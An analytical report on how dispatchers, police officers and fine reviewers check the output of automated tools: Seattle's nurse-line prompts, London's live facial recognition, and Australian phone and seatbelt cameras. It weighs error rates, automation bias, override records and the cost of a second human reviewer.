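The result is fragile. The researchers stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500, and they acknowledge that using a different random seed to fill in missing data can make the difference statistically insignificant. The group with advice also had more cases, possibly because some dispatchers repeated the comparison until they received advice. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias.

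Advice probably helped more in Sweden because dispatchers there had to choose between patients they already considered low-risk, and without help they did little better than chance. Copenhagen's dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of the flagged arrests. A police force or ambulance service that wants advisory software to improve decisions should probably start with the decisions its staff find hardest, even if the software is less accurate on them.

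### Seattle's prompts to use a nurse line

Seattle's fire department, which handles the city's medical 911 calls, has used Corti's software on live calls since December 2023. Callers were not told, and there was no public review before *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) appeared in The Seattle Times. The software listens to every medical call. When it classifies a caller as suitable for a nurse line, it shows the dispatcher a message suggesting a transfer.

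Seattle's nurse line began in February 2022 and connects callers to a centre in Texas run by the parent company of American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor. Nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send a car or order an ambulance. The city and AMR wanted the line to relieve a strained system. AMR was struggling to staff its ambulances, and Seattle had charged it almost $1.4 million in penalties for late arrivals in 2021.

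Transfers rose after the prompts began, but by less than first reported. In a 2024 Corti news release, Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of both Copenhagen studies, credited the technology with a 50 percent increase. The department told Beekman that the increase was 32 percent. Sayre had also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers' rates of nurse line use more similar, but he reported in 2025 that they had not.

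Ambulance trips fall by less than transfers rise, because many transferred callers still need an ambulance. Beekman's *10-hour ambulance delay puts Seattle's 911 call triage under scrutiny* reports about 8,000 transfers in 2025. According to AMR, 59 percent of the callers whom nurses assessed in 2024 went to hospital by ambulance and 14 percent in a ride-share car. If the prompts account for the whole 32 percent rise in transfers and those shares hold for the extra callers, the prompts would have produced about 1,900 of the 8,000 transfers and avoided roughly 800 ambulance trips a year. That is under 2 percent of the approximately 50,000 responses AMR makes in Seattle each year. About 1,100 more patients a year would also have waited for an ambulance ordered by a nurse.

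The fire department replies that its dispatchers remain in charge and that it doesn't penalise them for ignoring a prompt. Chief Harold Scoggins defended the nurse line to a City Council committee by saying, "We only have so many units to go out the door." Officials had no figures in May on whether the software helped patients. They told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating it, according to Beekman in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. Sayre's papers list that university as an affiliation, so the evaluation's independence depends on who carries it out.

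Seattle has since published a review of a different Corti product, an app that takes notes for ambulance crews. That review, the Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), does not cover the dispatch prompts.

### Unmeasured waits and a disputed death

Before 2022, AMR had to reach less urgent patients within an hour at least 90 percent of the time. That year the city exempted ambulances ordered by nurses from any time limit and stopped tracking them. More than 4,600 rides were exempt in 2025, and nobody at the city can say how long those patients typically waited.

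A lawsuit made one long wait public. Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 on 8 April 2022 because knee pain kept her from getting out of bed. A dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, where a nurse ordered an ambulance and recommended care within four hours. Hogan called back four times and told a dispatcher that she had congestive heart failure. The ambulance came more than ten hours after her first call and left without her. Six weeks later she was found dead in her apartment.

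Hogan's estate alleged that the delay amounted to gross negligence and caused her death. The city and AMR denied this. They argued that the evidence that the delay caused her death was too weak, partly because phone records show calls from her phone two days later. The judge found that the city had owed Hogan a duty of care and refused to dismiss the case because important facts were still in dispute. The estate then dropped its claim against the city and settled with AMR on confidential terms in the summer of 2026 (Beekman, *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman’s 10-hour ambulance wait*), so no court decided whether the wait caused her death.

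The software played no part in Hogan's transfer, because the live prompts started 20 months later. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls*, a machine-written summary, wrongly links the software to the lawsuit. The case is relevant because the prompts now send more callers into the same arrangement, with the same exemption from time limits. According to Beekman's *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight*, some other cities have kept response-time standards for ambulances that nurses order, or automatically raise a delayed patient's priority. Either measure would limit the harm from a wrong transfer, whether a person or a machine suggested it.

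### The cost of a wrong prompt

Dispatchers who follow a wrong prompt send help to someone who doesn't need it in Copenhagen, but withhold or delay help that someone needs in Seattle.

| Situation | Prompt to send help sooner | Prompt to send less |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher accepts a wrong prompt | An unneeded emergency response | A seriously ill patient goes to the nurse line |
| Dispatcher rejects a correct prompt | An arrest goes unrecognised | An ambulance goes to someone who could have done without it |
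| Who is likely to notice a wrong prompt | The ambulance crew, within minutes | The nurse, or perhaps nobody |

Let p be the chance that a prompt is correct, G the gain from following a correct one and L the loss from following a wrong one. Following the prompt is worthwhile if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, or:

p > L / (G + L)

Suppose, for illustration, that failing to send quick help to a seriously ill patient is 100 times as bad as sending an unneeded ambulance. For a prompt to send help, G is 100 and L is 1, so the dispatcher should follow it if it has more than about a 1 percent chance of being right. For a prompt to send less, G is 1 and L is 100, so it must be right more than 99 percent of the time. A prompt that is right 95 percent of the time would therefore be accurate enough to justify sending help but not to justify sending less.

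The ratio of 100 is probably too high for Seattle, where most callers considered for the nurse line have minor problems and a nurse provides a second check. If nurses quickly caught nine in ten wrong transfers, L would fall to about 10 and the required accuracy to 91 percent. But AMR says nurses rarely send callers back to the fire department, which could mean that few transfers are wrong or that nurses miss some of the wrong ones.

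A shortage of ambulances makes both kinds of error more harmful. An unneeded trip delays another patient, and a wrongly transferred patient waits longer because others go first. About three dozen patients who called after Hogan, and whom dispatchers had not sent to the nurse line, got an AMR ambulance before hers arrived. A shortage also makes a prompt to send less more tempting to accept, because dispatchers can see the callers still waiting but may never learn what happened to the one they transferred.

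### What records of overrides would show

Seattle's assurance that dispatchers make the decisions is hard to assess without knowing how often they reject the software's prompts and what happens afterwards. Neither the department nor Corti appears to have published this information. Lee and colleagues recommend that dispatch centres record the software's outputs, the overrides and the final decisions so that others can audit them.

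If dispatchers accept 95 percent of prompts, the software may be very good, they may have stopped checking it, or they may have been about to make the same choice anyway. Hiding some prompts at random shows how often dispatchers make the same choice without the advice. In the Swedish trial, they chose the software's preferred patient in 80.9 percent of cases when they could see the advice and in 54.0 percent when they couldn't, so the advice changed about 27 in every 100 decisions.

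Spangler and colleagues calculate that dispatchers would have chosen correctly in 72.2 percent of cases if they had always followed the software, instead of 68.3 percent. Dispatchers overrode it in about 19 percent of cases, so its choice must have been correct about 20 percentage points more often than theirs in those cases. They overrode it almost as often when it showed high confidence as when it showed low confidence, although it was considerably more accurate at high confidence. On average, their overrides made the results worse, as measured by vital signs. That is useful to know before requiring a human check, but dispatchers elsewhere would not necessarily override badly.

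The Copenhagen researchers recorded which alerts dispatchers ignored, but their published results give the response to false alerts only for both groups combined. Separate figures would be equally useful, because comparing them would show whether visible alerts caused unneeded emergency responses.

The Seattle department would need to follow up both accepted and rejected prompts. When a dispatcher rejects a prompt and sends an ambulance, the crew soon finds out whether the patient needed it. When a dispatcher accepts one, the department would have to check how long any ambulance took, whether the patient called again and whether a hospital admitted them over the next few days. Records of rejected prompts are much easier to collect, and they mostly identify ambulances that could have stayed free. A department that tuned the software on those records alone would gradually send more callers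 to the nurse line without learning which transfers were wrong. Sayre wants to extend the prompts to more serious calls, where wrong transfers would do more harm.

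## Live facial recognition in London and the officers who act on it

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people in a public place with a list of people the police want to find. When the software finds a likely match, it alerts officers nearby, who decide whether to stop the person. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) began trials in 2016 and now scans more than three million faces a year. The alerts are seldom wrong, but officers stop more than half of the people who are wrongly flagged. Wrong stops are therefore rare mainly because the software raises few false alerts, and much less because officers catch them.

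### From the watchlist to the identity check

The Met's policy allows three kinds of deployment (Holgate and Farbey, 2026, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*). Police can look for people at a crime or missing-person hotspot, protect an event or critical infrastructure, or act on specific intelligence that someone they are looking for will be at a particular place. Each deployment starts with a watchlist, which can include suspects, people wanted by the courts, missing people and offenders subject to court orders, depending on the purpose.

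Cameras on a van or a lamp post film a marked area. The software turns each face into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for every face on the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score between 0 and 1. If no score reaches the threshold, the software immediately deletes the person's biometric data and blurs the face on the officers' screens. Otherwise it raises an alert that shows the camera image and the watchlist image.

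Officers then compare the images and decide whether to approach the person. Under the Met's policy, an alert must not lead automatically to a stop, but officers are generally expected to speak to the person. They usually ask for proof of identity. An alert alone is not sufficient grounds for an arrest, a search or detention, so officers are supposed to make further enquiries first.

The number of false alerts depends on the threshold and on the length of the watchlist. Let q be the chance that the software wrongly matches a passer-by to one particular face on the list. With N faces on the list, the chance of a false alert for that passer-by is:

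1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, or about N × q when q is very small

The National Physical Laboratory tested the Met's software in 2023 at a threshold of 0.6 and found about one false alert per 60,000 faces with a watchlist of 1,000 people, and one per 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. Both results give a q of about 1 in 60 million. A force that makes its watchlist ten times longer should therefore expect about ten times as many false alerts from the same crowd, and needs officers to deal with them.

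### False alerts per face and per alert

According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the force's deployments led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. The software scanned over three million faces and raised ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. Officers spoke to six of the ten people wrongly flagged, for less than five minutes each, and did not stop the other four.

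The Met describes this as a false alert rate of 0.0003 percent, which is ten divided by three million. That rate correctly measures the risk to a passer-by, but an officer looking at an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false. Big Brother Watch, a civil-liberties group that opposes the technology, told the BBC that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. If so, there were more than 1,900 alerts, and at most about 0.5 percent of them were false. South East Londoner, a local news site, gives a similar figure of 0.56 percent for 2025, down from 87.5 percent in 2020.

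| Deployments | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Met, 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 1 in 33,435 | 2.1% |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | About 1 in 300,000 | About 0.5% |
| Met's Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | 1 in 470,000 | Under 1% |
| British Transport Police, February to June 2026 | 1 in 330,000 | 100% (one alert) |

The fall during 2024 probably owes a lot to the threshold, which the Met raised from 0.6 to 0.64 in July of that year.

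The British Transport Police, who police the railways, had a very different result. Their cameras scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch (2026, *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*). The trial was due to last six months, but the force extended it to November and added Underground stations (British Transport Police, *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*). By late September the trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, but had still produced only one false match and led directly to no arrests (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*).

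The software was no more prone to false alerts at stations than on the street, but correct alerts were missing. At the Met's rate of roughly one correct alert per 1,600 faces, 330,000 faces would have produced about 200. One possible explanation is that few people on the watchlist passed through the stations, particularly if the list was short. Passengers could also avoid the cameras, since the British Transport Police put up signs and offer other routes. Or people on the list may have walked past and the software failed to recognise them.

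### Why misses need planted volunteers

Deployment records cannot show how many wanted people the system misses, because a miss leaves almost no trace. If someone on the watchlist walks past and scores below the threshold, the software deletes their biometric data as it does for everyone else, and nobody learns that a wanted person was there. The Met has recorded few false alerts, but that could be true whether the system finds nearly every wanted person who passes or only half of them.

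To measure how often the software misses people on a watchlist, police need to know which of them walked past. They can put volunteers on a test watchlist, send them through the crowd at known times and count how many the software detects. If 200 volunteers each pass once and the software detects 160, the detection rate is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The volunteers should include people in hats and glasses, and their watchlist photographs should be as old and as low in quality as those the police use. Police in Berlin tested facial recognition with volunteers. In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Fussey and Murray (2019) doubt whether the Met considered doing the same.

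The early London trials show how many correct alerts a higher threshold can eliminate. Fussey, a sociologist, and Murray, a human rights lawyer, observed six trials in 2018 and 2019 and published the similarity scores from the last four. The threshold was 0.55, and the table shows how many alerts would have remained at higher settings.

| Threshold | Alerts confirmed correct | Other alerts |
|---|---|---|
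| 0.55 (the actual setting) | 8 | 29 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.64 | 3 | 0 |

The other alerts were false or never resolved. A setting of 0.64 would have removed all of them, but also five of the eight correct alerts. The Met has since changed its software, and scores from different versions are not comparable, so the current setting may miss far fewer people. The Met could find out by testing the current software at 0.64 with volunteers in a real street.

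Researchers could also use volunteers to test the officers. If the test watchlist included some volunteers' brothers or sisters, the software would raise false alerts about people who really do look alike, and the researchers would see how many of these alerts the officers rejected.

### Eight Black people among ten false alerts

The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people in the Met's false alerts were Black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant.

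That is hard to accept if the comparison is with the people who pass the cameras. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) lists areas with large Black populations where the Met has used the cameras, the highest being Thornton Heath at 40 percent. Even if 40 percent of everyone scanned in London had been Black, the chance of eight or more Black people among ten false alerts would be:

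45 × 0.4⁸ × 0.6² + 10 × 0.4⁹ × 0.6 + 0.4¹⁰ = 0.012

This is about 1 percent, well below the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. About half of the people scanned would have to be Black before the result stopped being significant.

The imbalance could arise even if the software recognises Black faces as accurately as any others. False matches tend to link people of the same sex and ethnic group, so a watchlist with many Black people on it will produce more false alerts about Black passers-by. The Met may have allowed for this in its own comparison. According to the Met's evidence to the High Court, the National Physical Laboratory found no significant differences by race or gender at the settings the Met uses. But false alerts are so rare at those settings that a test would probably have few to compare. Whatever the cause, Black Londoners suffer most of the harm from the remaining errors.

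### Cameras that run only when officers are there

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police tested fixed cameras at two places on the high street in Croydon, south London. Staff watched the feeds remotely, which freed the specialist vans for use elsewhere, but they switched the cameras on only when officers were in the street to respond. Officers made 173 arrests over 24 operations, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. More than 470,000 people walked past the cameras, which produced one false alert.

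Remote monitoring needs fewer staff to watch screens, but an officer still has to stop the suspect. If a wanted man triggers an alert at 3 a.m. and the nearest free officer is 20 minutes away, he will be gone before the officer arrives. Chicago's gunshot sensors ran all the time, and officers had to leave other work whenever they raised an alert. In Croydon, commanders decided in advance how many officers to commit and for how long, so responding to alerts could not take more officer time than they had set aside. However, wanted people can pass freely whenever the cameras are off.

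Even a staffed deployment can run out of officers. In Romford in January 2019, one of the trials that Fussey and Murray observed ended early because too many officers were busy with arrests. Only two of that day's eight arrests came from alerts by the main cameras. Most of the others involved people who had tried to avoid the cameras or whom shop security guards had caught nearby. At a second Romford trial, two alerts came a minute apart, and the control room was too busy with the first to pass on the second.

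The Met's headline figure of one arrest every 35 minutes is based on the time the cameras were running, not on staff time. At that rate, the 173 arrests took about 100 hours of camera time, or just over four hours per operation. If ten officers took part in each operation, the pilot used about 1,000 officer-hours, or nearly six per arrest, excluding the time spent taking suspects into custody. The real number of officers may be quite different. Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, has asked the Met to publish the full financial and operational costs of its deployments.

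Six officer-hours could still be less than a conventional search takes. Officers looking for a wanted person otherwise visit old addresses and often find nobody in, and no team could compare more than 4,600 passing faces an hour with a watchlist from memory. Halfway through the pilot, the Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon* reported that fixed cameras had cut the average time to locate a wanted person by more than half compared with vans. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, says in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that the technology saves officer time. That is plausible, but showing it would require comparing the officer-hours per arrest for facial recognition and conventional searches, for similar suspects.

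Some correct alerts also take officers' time without leading to an arrest. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. Police may consider such checks worthwhile, but they add to officers' work that day.

The Met also reports that crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5 percent from the same period a year earlier. This is weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime, because there is no similar area for comparison.

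### How officers judged alerts in the early trials

The most detailed account of how officers in London check facial recognition alerts, by Fussey and Murray, is seven years old. They sat with officers in the control room, followed what happened on the street and analysed 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the person in the other 26 cases, but lost four people in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, the system had correctly identified 8 and misidentified 14.

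The check did some good, as 8 of the 22 people stopped (36 percent) were correct matches, compared with only 8 of the 42 alerts (19 percent). But officers accepted the first seven alerts, only one of which was correct, and did not reject any until midway through the third trial. Briefings may have encouraged this. Officers heard that they should never rely on an alert alone, but one briefing also described the system as "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

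During the second Romford trial, officers in the van would attempt a stop when they disagreed about a match. At a trial in Soho, one officer was still deliberating, and leaning towards rejecting a match because of an age difference, when a colleague left the van and stopped the man. The match was the only one confirmed correct that day. In Romford, street officers arrested someone whose match the control room had rejected, and the match was correct. Officers can also wrongly reject matches, and nobody checked the identity of most of the people whose matches they rejected.

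One false alert in Soho ended in an arrest because the person was wanted for a different offence, which did not qualify for the watchlist. The Met now says that nobody has been arrested as a result of a false alert. This is true only if the Soho arrest is attributed to the other offence and not to the alert.

More recent figures suggest that officers still catch only a minority of false alerts. There were 12 false alerts from January to 10 October 2025, and officers had no contact with the person in four of them. The false alerts that remain at a higher threshold are harder to reject because they involve people who look very much like someone on the list, so these figures don't mean that officers have become worse at the task.

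### How a machine's verdict sways the comparison of faces

Laboratory experiments help explain why people accept wrong matches. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers saw a label with each pair showing an earlier decision on whether the faces matched, and learned whether a computer or a person had made that decision. Others saw no label. The labels shifted ratings by a full step on the response scale. Labels from a person had as much influence as those from a computer, although the volunteers trusted people less than computers at this task.

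The volunteers could tell matching from non-matching pairs equally well with and without labels, but the labels changed how much similarity they required before calling a pair a match. As a hypothetical example, suppose an officer with no label wrongly accepts 16 percent of non-matching pairs and wrongly rejects 16 percent of matching ones. If a "match" label makes the officer somewhat more willing to accept, wrong acceptances might rise to 31 percent and wrong rejections fall to 7 percent, even though the officer can tell the pairs apart just as well. Every alert that police officers check carries such a label, because the software shows them only the pairs it has matched.

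Later work found that people also fail to correct the mistakes of software that is better than they are. *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023) reports five experiments in which volunteers matched faces with advice that was more than 90 percent accurate. The advice improved their accuracy, but never to the level of the software alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often accepted its mistakes, even on pairs that people usually find easy.

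Specialist training can improve face matching, though ordinary experience may not. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) asked people to pick a match from software-generated lists of similar faces. Passport officers who did this every day were no better than students, and both groups were wrong about half the time. Specialist facial examiners scored 20 percentage points higher. All these experiments used photographs, while an officer in the street can also look at the person's height and build and ask for a name.

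A visual check is more useful when more alerts are false. At the unlabelled officer's error rates above, checking the 42 alerts from the early trials would have prevented about 29 of up to 34 wrong stops and missed one of the eight correct matches. If only ten of 2,000 alerts are false, as in the Met's recent deployments, the same check prevents about eight wrong stops but lets more than 300 correctly matched people go. The Met's officers so have good reason to trust most alerts, and the main protection for someone wrongly flagged is a quick and polite identity check.

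### Shaun Thompson's stop

That protection failed Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence. On 23 February 2024, cameras near London Bridge station matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist for breaching bail after allegedly assaulting Thompson. Officers doubted that he was the man on the list but questioned him and asked him to prove who he was. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest. A copy of his passport photograph on his phone confirmed his identity.

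According to South East Londoner, officers held Thompson for 30 minutes although he had shown them several identity documents. He told the court that the experience left him angry, distressed and afraid of another misidentification. The Met later paid him a settlement.

The officers doubted the match but continued the stop, so automation bias does not fully explain what happened. Telling officers to think critically about alerts is of limited use unless the policy also specifies when they should let the person go.

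### What the High Court decided

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in the High Court and lost in April 2026. They accepted that police have the power to use live facial recognition, but argued that the policy breached the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly because it gave officers too much freedom over where, why and against whom to use the technology.

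The judges disagreed, finding that the rules on purposes, watchlists and locations, together with approval by senior officers, prevent arbitrary decisions. A crime hotspot, for example, must be a small area in the top quarter of its police district for crime or for growth in crime. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled against an earlier policy in South Wales that lacked clear limits on who could be on a watchlist and where police could use the cameras.

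The High Court's ruling barely addresses how well officers check alerts. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or bring a claim under the duty of public bodies to consider equality (*Press Summary*, 2026). Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The court did not have to decide how many false alerts are acceptable or how long an innocent person may be detained.

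The decision strengthened the Met's political position. In July the London Assembly voted 14 to 3 for a motion supporting continued use, according to its *Live Facial Recognition* (2026).

### What a second reviewer would cost

The European Union's AI Act, which does not apply in Britain, goes further in regulating the check itself. Article 14 requires that people who oversee high-risk systems can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

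The two-person requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Live identification in public places is largely a police activity, so member states could exempt most of it. Article 5 already limits police to a few uses of live identification, such as finding missing people and suspects in serious crimes, and normally requires a court or independent authority to approve them first. Article 14 was originally due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027.

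If the Met handles 2,000 alerts a year and a second look takes a minute, the extra review would take only about 33 hours a year. Keeping a second trained person available whenever the cameras are on would take more staff time. For the Croydon pilot, it would have meant about 100 more staff hours over six months, or fewer if one remote reviewer covered several sites. Delay also matters, because a person walking at normal speed covers about 40 metres in 30 seconds, and officers in the early trials lost 4 of the 26 people they tried to stop.

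Requiring a second reviewer to agree also reduces wrong stops but lets more correctly flagged people go. Suppose each reviewer accepts 95 percent of correct alerts and 60 percent of false ones, roughly the share of wrongly flagged people whom the Met's officers stopped. If the two judge independently, together they will accept 90 percent of correct alerts and 36 percent of false ones. In a year with ten false alerts and 2,000 correct ones, wrong stops would fall from six to between three and four, while the number of people wrongly let go would rise from 100 to 195.

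Real reviewers would not be fully independent, since both see the same images and know that the software found a match. If the second also knows that the first accepted the match, the experiment by Howard and colleagues suggests that this will sway them too. Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar face matching*, found that pairs working together matched faces more accurately than individuals, so discussion can help, but the Act requires separate confirmation.

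The rule would also have reversed the Met's early practice of attempting a stop when officers disagreed. In Soho, officers following it might have let the day's only correctly matched person walk away. For a short-staffed force whose alerts are nearly always right, a second reviewer for every alert is probably not worth the staff time. The force could instead require one when the score is just above the threshold, where false alerts are most likely, or before officers detain someone who has been unable to prove their identity.

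## Traffic-offence cameras in Australia and review in stages

Officials can fine a driver for holding a phone on the basis of a clear photograph, without stopping the car, and several people can check the photograph over the following days. Queensland, New South Wales and Victoria run camera programmes in which software discards most images and people review the rest in stages. The software saves a great deal of staff time, though reviewers reject most of what it flags. No state seems to have published a test of the people who make the final decision, so the share of wrong fines is unknown.

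### From 208 million assessments to 114,000 fines

Queensland began fining drivers caught by its phone and seatbelt cameras in November 2021. Software examines each photograph for a driver holding a phone and for a missing or badly worn seatbelt. If it finds neither, the camera deletes the image. Otherwise an employee of the contractor that runs the cameras checks a version cropped to hide people's identities. Two people at the Queensland Revenue Office then review whatever the contractor passes on and decide whether to issue a fine.

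The figures for 2024 come from the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025).

| Stage | Cases examined | Cases passed on | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 208.4 million | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Contractor's reviewers | 2.7 million | 137,000 | 5% |
| Revenue office | 137,000 | 114,000 (fined) | 83% |

About 4 in 100 of the cases the software flagged ended in a fine. The software can assess the same photograph for both offences, so the first row counts assessments, not vehicles. The fines include some that the state later withdrew.

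At ten seconds each, the 208.4 million assessments would take people about 580,000 hours, or about 360 full-time staff working 1,600 hours a year. Checking each photograph for both offences at once might halve that. No government is likely to hire 180 people to check the photographs, and they would probably do it badly, since only one assessment in 1,800 led to a fine. At the same speed, the contractor's reviewers need about 7,500 hours. If each of the two officials spends a minute on each case, the whole human review takes about 12,000 hours, or seven or eight full-time staff.

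None of this work requires a police officer. The fine goes out by post, so a camera alert never needs a responder, whereas every gunshot alert in Chicago needed one.

### Good filtering or weak checking

The contractor's reviewers reject 95 percent of what they see, so they are not just approving the software's suggestions. The rejected alerts were not necessarily all false, because reviewers may also reject a photograph that is too unclear to prove an offence, and some people are exempt from wearing a seatbelt. The low precision is also partly a choice. The Queensland Audit Office notes that sending many images to the contractor lets people check more of the software's work while its accuracy improves.

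Each stage of review raises the share of offences among the cases passed to the next. About one in 24 of the contractor's images led to a fine, compared with five in six of the cases that reached the revenue office. The contractor's staff may therefore come to reject images too readily, letting some offenders escape fines, and the officials may come to approve them too readily, fining some drivers wrongly.

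The revenue office's 83 percent approval rate is compatible with very different error rates. In this illustration, only the total numbers of cases and fines are real.

| | Good filtering, careful officials | Poorer filtering, weak checking |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reaching officials | 137,000 | 137,000 |
| Real offences among them | 114,000 | 95,900 |
| Other cases | 23,000 | 41,100 |
| Other cases that officials approve | 0 | 18,100 |
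| Total fines | 114,000 | 114,000 |

In the right-hand column nearly 16 percent of fines are wrong, but the published figures would look exactly the same.

Managers could tell the two apart by planting cases with known answers, such as staged photographs of drivers holding wallets, in the officials' ordinary work. Let F be the share of all cases that officials approve, a the share of real offences they approve and b the share of other cases they approve. The share of incoming cases that are real offences is then:

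g = (F − b) / (a − b)

If officials approved every planted offence and 44 percent of the planted wallets, a would be 1 and b would be 0.44. With F at 0.83, g would be about 0.70, as in the right-hand column. With 400 planted cases that contain no offence, b could be estimated to within about 5 percentage points. The planted cases have to be about as hard as the real ones, or the officials will seem more accurate than they are.

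A fresh panel could also review a random sample of issued fines without knowing the earlier decision. That would catch careless approvals, but if a photograph is misleading, the panel may make the same mistake as the officials.

In 2022, Queensland's privacy consultants recommended something similar, a long-term analysis of how accurate the revenue office's quality-assurance reviewers were. The state had not done this analysis by May 2024, according to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024). The assessment describes the second official's job as quality assurance of cases that a colleague has already accepted. If the second official can see that decision, it will probably sway them, as labels did in the face-matching experiments.

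### The images that nobody keeps

Planted cases test the reviewers, but they can't show how many offences the software misses on the road. To estimate that, someone has to check a random sample of the images the software discards.

The sample would have to be large. Suppose the software missed as many offences in 2024 as ended in fines. About one in every 1,800 of its 205.7 million discards would then be a missed offence, and a sample of 50,000 would contain about 28. If the software caught nine offences in ten, the same sample would contain about three. Reviewing the sample would take around 140 hours, which is manageable even for a small team. Reviewers can easily overlook offences this rare, so managers would need to add some known ones to the sample. They could also take more of the sample from images that scored just below the software's threshold, where most misses probably are, and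 adjust for this in the estimate.

The sample has to be taken quickly. New South Wales usually deletes images within an hour if they show no offence. Victoria has 24 hours to delete images its software rejects, but may keep images for up to six months for monitoring.

Victoria's justice department does retrieve some discarded images from the cameras to check the software, according to the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), but the report gives no miss rate. The department kept some of these images for longer than six months, in breach of privacy rules, and its procedure allowed it to keep images indefinitely if it used them to improve the software. Six months should be plenty of time for an audit of discarded images, so the privacy rules don't prevent one. Queensland's transport department checks every week that the software's results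 agree with human assessments, but the Queensland Audit Office doesn't specify whether those checks include discarded images.

If an agency can run only one of these tests, it should probably test the final reviewers, because a wrong seatbelt fine in New South Wales costs somebody 423 Australian dollars, while a missed offence lets one driver off.

### What Queensland's auditor concluded

The Queensland Audit Office found that the state had sensible controls on the cameras, including human review at two organisations, contractual accuracy targets and a right to contest a fine in court. But it concluded that the transport department was "not effectively identifying and managing aspects of ethical risks". The department had not done the full ethical risk assessment that state policy has required since September 2024, so it could not know whether these controls were complete or effective. The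 department agreed to every recommendation addressed to it, including one to assess ethical risks in all its AI systems.

The numbers at each stage are better evidence of workload than of the programme's accuracy, although the audit presents them as insight into accuracy. The fall from 208.4 million assessments to 2.7 million shows how much work the software removed, but it could have been just as large if the software had discarded half the offences.

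Outsiders have had little success in getting error rates. In February 2025, a member of parliament asked for the false-positive and false-negative rates from accuracy tests, but the transport minister gave none and referred the matter to the Treasurer (Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025)). QCCL's *Letter to Department of Transport concerning camera detected seatbelt offences* recounts that the department told the civil-liberties group the cameras undergo "comprehensive accuracy checks" but said it could not release the supplier's commercially sensitive information. A supplier may have good reason to keep its software secret, but that is a poor reason to withhold the error rate of a system that issues fines, especially for the stage that public officials carry out.

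Human review also reduces privacy, because each extra reviewer is another person looking into people's cars. The cameras sometimes photograph nudity, drug use or domestic violence, and the privacy assessment mentions an internal case in which someone accessed and disclosed camera images without permission.

### New South Wales and the proposal to remove reviewers

In New South Wales, the software flagged 85,328 possible seatbelt offences in the first year of enforcement and 72,104 ended in fines, so reviewers rejected about 16 percent. Collis (2026), in *AI road cameras rake in $100m as drivers fight fines*, credits these numbers to parliamentary data but does not identify the document. But Collis also gives more than 126,000 seatbelt fines for the same financial year, and Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026) reports 126,728 from a study by the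 motoring organisation NRMA. The smaller figures may cover only part of the year.

The 85,328 New South Wales cases had probably already passed an earlier human check, like the 137,000 that reached Queensland's revenue office. The approval rates at that point are almost the same, at 84 percent in New South Wales and 83 percent in Queensland. The gap between 84 percent and the 4 percent figure for Queensland's software is therefore not good evidence that the New South Wales software is more accurate.

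The distinction now matters because the state's transport agency has proposed ending human review and issuing fines automatically. WhichCar reported in July 2026 that the proposal had not yet gone to the government. If the agency removed only the last check, about one fine in six would be one that reviewers now reject. If it removed all human review and its software performed like Queensland's, it would issue about 24 fines for every one that reviewers now approve.

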